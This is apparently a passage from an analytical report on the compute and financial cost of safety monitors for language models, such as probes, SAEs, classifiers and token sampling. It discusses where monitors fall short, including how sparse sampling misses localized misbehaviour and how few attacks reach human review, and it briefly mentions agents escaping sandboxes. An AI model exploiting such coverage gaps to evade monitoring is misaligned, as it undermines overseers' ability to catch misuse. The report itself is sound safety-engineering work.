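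The overhead such a price adds depends on what a session costs to serve. At 3.4 cents per session, the monitor adds 1% if a session costs $3.40 to serve, and 10% if it costs 34 cents. The cost of catching a dangerous session also depends on the detection rate. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous. Screening 10,000 sessions costs $340, so each dangerous session caught costs $425 if the monitor catches 80% of them, and $1,700 if it catches 20%. The higher figure is more than the language model would cost per case if it caught everything.

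### Goodfire's monitor for Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* gives a much fuller account of an earlier monitor, which the Japanese internet company Rakuten deployed to screen messages to its AI agents. Goodfire says the monitor looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese, so that Rakuten can filter them out before processing the messages further. The monitor uses a sidecar, a separate copy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside the model answering the user. An SAE with 32,768 features reads the sidecar's activations at layer 12, and a small classifier uses the features to label each token.

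Goodfire estimates that, for comparable accuracy, the monitor is 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. A Goodfire sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives a range of 15 to 500 times cheaper. The saving depends mostly on which language model the customer would otherwise have used.

Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the sidecar. It needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token, and the SAE encoder adds only 1.7% to that. Goodfire tested the monitor on chunks of 128 tokens that overlap by 32, so it processed about a third more tokens than the text contains. With that overlap, the sidecar would add about 40% to the FLOPs a model the size of Gemma 3 27B needs to serve each screened token. Stopping the sidecar after layer 12 would reduce that to about 14%.

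A developer that monitors its own model doesn't need a sidecar, because it has already done the computation that makes up most of what Rakuten pays for. Rakuten's savings are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier developer could save. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that probes recognised conversations that might lead to significant harm about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors did, using about a millionth of the computation.

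The Rakuten monitor had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find personal details. An F1 of 96% could mean that the monitor misses 4% of the details and that 4% of its flags are wrong, but other combinations give the same score. F1 does not measure the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags.

Goodfire and Rakuten had to train the monitor on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy. On real messages, the SAE probes found more personal details than probes on the raw activations did. But a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller text model, matched the SAE probes when a detection had to fit a detail's exact boundaries, and did better than them when covering half of the detail was enough. A text classifier might therefore have been cheaper for this one task. Goodfire argues that a customer can add many more probes to the sidecar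 at negligible extra cost, whereas each new task for a fine-tuned model means more training or another model to run.

Rakuten's case is good evidence that a company will run an SAE in production. It is weaker evidence about monitoring for misuse, because people seeking help with weapons try to disguise their requests, while customers rarely try to disguise their address.

Goodfire also sells what it is measuring. It lists Anthropic among its investors, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company. Altman was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, so the talks do not show that OpenAI wanted to buy monitors.

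### From an overhead to a bill

A simple break-even model can show how a monitor's overhead would affect a large developer's finances. Let S be the yearly cost of serving a model without a monitor, R the yearly revenue from serving it, and f the monitor's overhead as a share of S.

A developer that can get more accelerators keeps all its customers and pays an extra fS. If some of its own accelerators are idle, it pays less, mostly for electricity. A developer already using every accelerator it can get can serve only 1/(1 + f) of its previous traffic, so it loses f/(1 + f) of its sales.

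The table uses an invented developer with a serving bill of $10 billion and revenue of $20 billion.

| Overhead f | Extra cost if it can add accelerators | Share of sales lost at full capacity | Revenue lost at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 billion | 1.0% | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | 4.8% | $1.0 billion |
| 20% | $2.0 billion | 16.7% | $3.3 billion |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | 20.0% | $4.0 billion |

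Running out of accelerators makes the monitor more expensive whenever R is greater than (1 + f)S, which is true for any developer that makes a profit on serving after paying for the monitor. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because a sensible company would cut its least valuable traffic first, such as requests from free users or large overnight jobs. But even $0.1 billion a year justifies a good deal of engineering work to make a monitor cheaper.

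### Refusals and avoided losses

Wrongly refused requests also cost money. If a monitor refuses a share r of legitimate requests, and each refusal costs the developer k times the revenue from an average request, the developer loses r × k × R a year, where R is its yearly revenue. With Anthropic's shadow-deployment rate of 0.05% and k = 1, the invented developer loses $10 million, a tenth of the computing cost of a monitor with 1% overhead. If a customer cancels a subscription over a refusal, the developer loses much more than the revenue from one request. With k = 10, the loss is $100 million, which equals the computing cost.

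The losses would be $76 million and $760 million at the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Once a monitor's overhead falls to about 1%, a developer may therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by making the monitor cheaper to run.

Against these costs, the developer can set the losses that the monitor prevents. Let A be the loss the developer expects per year without a monitor, from lawsuits, lost business, damaged systems and forced pauses, and let q be the share of it that the monitor prevents. When the developer can add accelerators, the monitor pays for itself as long as f is below

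f* = (qA − rkR) / S.

Suppose the developer faces a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $10 billion, so that A is $1 billion, and the monitor prevents half of the expected loss. With r at 0.05% and k = 1, the monitor is worth running at any overhead up to 4.9%. If A is $100 million, the limit falls to 0.4%, and if A is $5 billion, it rises to about 25%. At full capacity, each percentage point of overhead costs more, so the limit with A at $1 billion falls to about 2.5%.

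Nobody can estimate A very precisely, since serious incidents are rare and a new model may fail in new ways. A includes only the developer's own losses, so a monitor can lose the developer money even when its benefit to society is well above its cost.

### Why there is no single threshold

The limit f* can vary widely across one company's traffic. In the example with a limit of 4.9%, suppose that agents with access to tools account for 10% of the serving bill but 90% of the expected loss, and that the monitor works equally well everywhere. Monitoring the agents would prevent $450 million of losses, so the developer could spend up to 45% of the cost of serving them. Monitoring everything else would prevent only $50 million, and the limit there would be about 0.5%.

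This may explain much of the difference between the two overheads developers have published. OpenAI's 20% applies to monitored internal inference, including training runs in which agents have broken out of their sandboxes. Anthropic's 1% is a projection for customer traffic, most of which is harmless. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that one company values monitoring more than the other.

The limit also changes if the developer cannot release its model without the monitor. The hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year from its model after serving costs. If it could otherwise sell only an older model that earns $8 billion, the monitor is worth up to $2 billion a year, an overhead of 20%, even if it prevents no incidents. If the developer is running at full capacity, the limit is 11%. With no older model to sell, the developer could accept an overhead of up to 100% before its profit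 disappeared.

A rival that sells an equally good model without a monitor would change this calculation, because customers might switch to it if the monitored model were more expensive or refused more requests. If the rule also applied to the rival, both companies could pass some of the cost on to customers.

### How much cheaper each method must become

OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of what monitors cost them, but these don't show the most they would pay. The targets in the next table, 1% and 5% of serving cost, are therefore inferences. The 1% target is close to Anthropic's projected monitoring cost for customer traffic. The 5% target allows for higher-stakes traffic and is still a quarter of the percentage OpenAI pays on the inference it monitors.

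The overheads in the table are the FLOP estimates for Gemma 3 27B, and each gain is the overhead divided by the target.

| Monitor | Overhead, as a share of the FLOPs for serving | Gain needed to reach 1% | Gain needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all layers | 0.001% | None | None |
| 1,000 linear probes, all layers | 1.2% | 1.2-fold | None |
| Probe that escalates 5% of traffic to a 4-billion-parameter classifier | 0.75% | None | None |
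| 4-billion-parameter classifier on all traffic | 15% | 15-fold | 3-fold |
| SAE encoders with 65,536 features, four layers | 5.2% | 5-fold | Almost none |
| SAE encoders with 16,384 features, all layers | 20% | 20-fold | 4-fold |
| SAE encoders with 65,536 features, all layers | 81% | About 80-fold | 16-fold |
| SAE encoders with 262,144 features, all layers | 323% | About 320-fold | 65-fold |
| Describing every token in 100 words or word pieces | 10,000% | 10,000-fold | 2,000-fold |

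The gains required for SAEs may be underestimated, because SAE weights take memory from the KV cache. If each copy of the model runs on a single 80 GB accelerator, using the smallest encoders at all layers would require 72% more accelerators, so cutting the overhead to 1% would take a 72-fold gain instead of a 20-fold one. Encoders with 65,536 features at all layers would not fit on that accelerator alongside the model.

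Cheaper hardware alone will not produce these gains. If the price of computation halves, the monitor and serving the model both cost half as much, so the overhead stays the same. To reduce the overhead, developers have to cut the monitor's cost faster than the model's. Anthropic did this with its text classifiers when it cut their cost to between a half and a third of what it was by changing the underlying model and improving the software. Developers would need between nine and fourteen successive improvements of that size to bring the cost of describing every token down to 1% of the cost of serving.

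For SAEs, a developer can get much of the gain by reading fewer layers or computing fewer features. Reading four layers instead of 62 cuts the overhead about 15-fold. Computing only 1,000 selected features cuts it from 81% to 0.02%, far below either target. A developer therefore needs the 80-fold gain only if it wants every feature at every layer, for example because nobody knows in advance which features will matter. Computing them all is reasonable in an investigation, but an operator looking for known kinds of misuse probably doesn't need to.

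Methods that describe activations in words have less room for such savings. Explanations of 10 tokens instead of 100 would cut the cost 10-fold, and a verbalizer with a tenth of the served model's parameters would cut it another 10-fold. Even then, the method would cost as much as serving the model, and the explanations might well be less accurate. Anthropic allows nearly 500 tokens per explanation, and at that length the cost would have to fall roughly 50,000-fold to reach 1% of the cost of serving the model.

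### Checking a sample instead

A developer can also meet the budget today by running an expensive monitor on less of the traffic. Describing one token in 10,000 costs 1% of the serving cost, the same as describing every token with a method 10,000 times cheaper. Sampling gives the developer far less information for the same money, though how much this matters depends on what the monitor is for.

A sample of tokens, like a sample of transcripts, is better for measuring how common something is than for catching individual cases. A million conversations of 2,000 tokens each would yield about 200,000 explanations. If a model showed signs of suspecting a test at one token in 1,000, the sample would contain about 200 such tokens, enough for a decent estimate of the rate.

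At the same rate, a 2,000-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one described token. If signs of misbehaviour appear at 100 tokens, the chance of describing at least one of those tokens is 1%. The chance is still under 10% for 1,000 tokens and passes 95% only at about 30,000. These figures assume that the explanation of a relevant token always reveals the misbehaviour. If only one in ten explanations does, the signs have to appear at about ten times as many tokens for the same chance of detection.

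An experiment in *Speculative Probing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a dangerous passage leaves traces in the activations of surrounding tokens, where a monitor that reads only a sample of tokens might detect them. The researchers inserted personal information into half of a set of documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to identify those documents. A small neural network that read a single vector summarising the whole text was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two probes that could pick out particular positions were right on all 100 test documents, so the evidence was evidently present but too local for the summary to preserve reliably.

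Sampling tokens at random has a similar problem. If the inserted passage takes up 40 of the 2,048 tokens and a monitor reads 20 tokens at random, it has only about a one-in-three chance of reading any of the passage. Twenty tokens is also about 1% of the document, a hundred times the rate the budget allows for verbal descriptions.

Both successful probes were small. One was MultiMax, the design from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini. *Speculative Probing* introduced the other, which trains only about 8,200 parameters and otherwise reuses a layer the model already has for predicting several tokens ahead. For a known target such as personal information, running a cheap probe on every token is therefore a much better use of the budget than running an expensive monitor on a few.

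A probe can also choose which tokens the verbalizer explains. If the probe reads every token and selects the most suspicious one in every 10,000, the verbalizer still costs 1% of serving, but its explanations cover the tokens most likely to matter to an investigator. However, the explanations would no longer give an unbiased estimate of how common a behaviour is, and they would rarely cover anything the probe had not learned to detect. A developer who wants both unbiased estimates and explanations of suspicious tokens could split the budget, explaining one random token and one suspicious token in every 20,000.

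SAEs need much less aggressive sampling. If the encoders that add 81% overhead ran on only one request in 80, their average overhead would fall to about 1%. ORIGAMI, the serving system by Blum and colleagues, would allow this because it can turn a monitor on or off for each request.

ORIGAMI can also return an inactive monitor's memory to the KV cache, but this memory is harder to save if the sampled requests arrive at random. A batch of 32 requests has a 33% chance of including at least one sampled request, and the monitor's encoders then have to be in memory for the whole batch. A developer would probably do better to send the sampled requests to a few dedicated servers and leave the encoders off the rest. The dedicated servers would need more memory, but the others would lose no capacity.

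Sampling also makes a monitor's price hard to interpret unless the developer says how much traffic the monitor covers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. It also recommends reporting the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review, because later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged correctly. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which GovAI considers weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

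These shares multiply, so if a company monitors 20% of its traffic, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that traffic, and later filters keep half of those flags, a person sees 9% of all attacks. Doubling the coverage would double both that share and the monitor's running cost. Filters that kept every correct flag would also double the share of attacks a person sees, with no extra computation for the monitor, although staff would have more cases to read.
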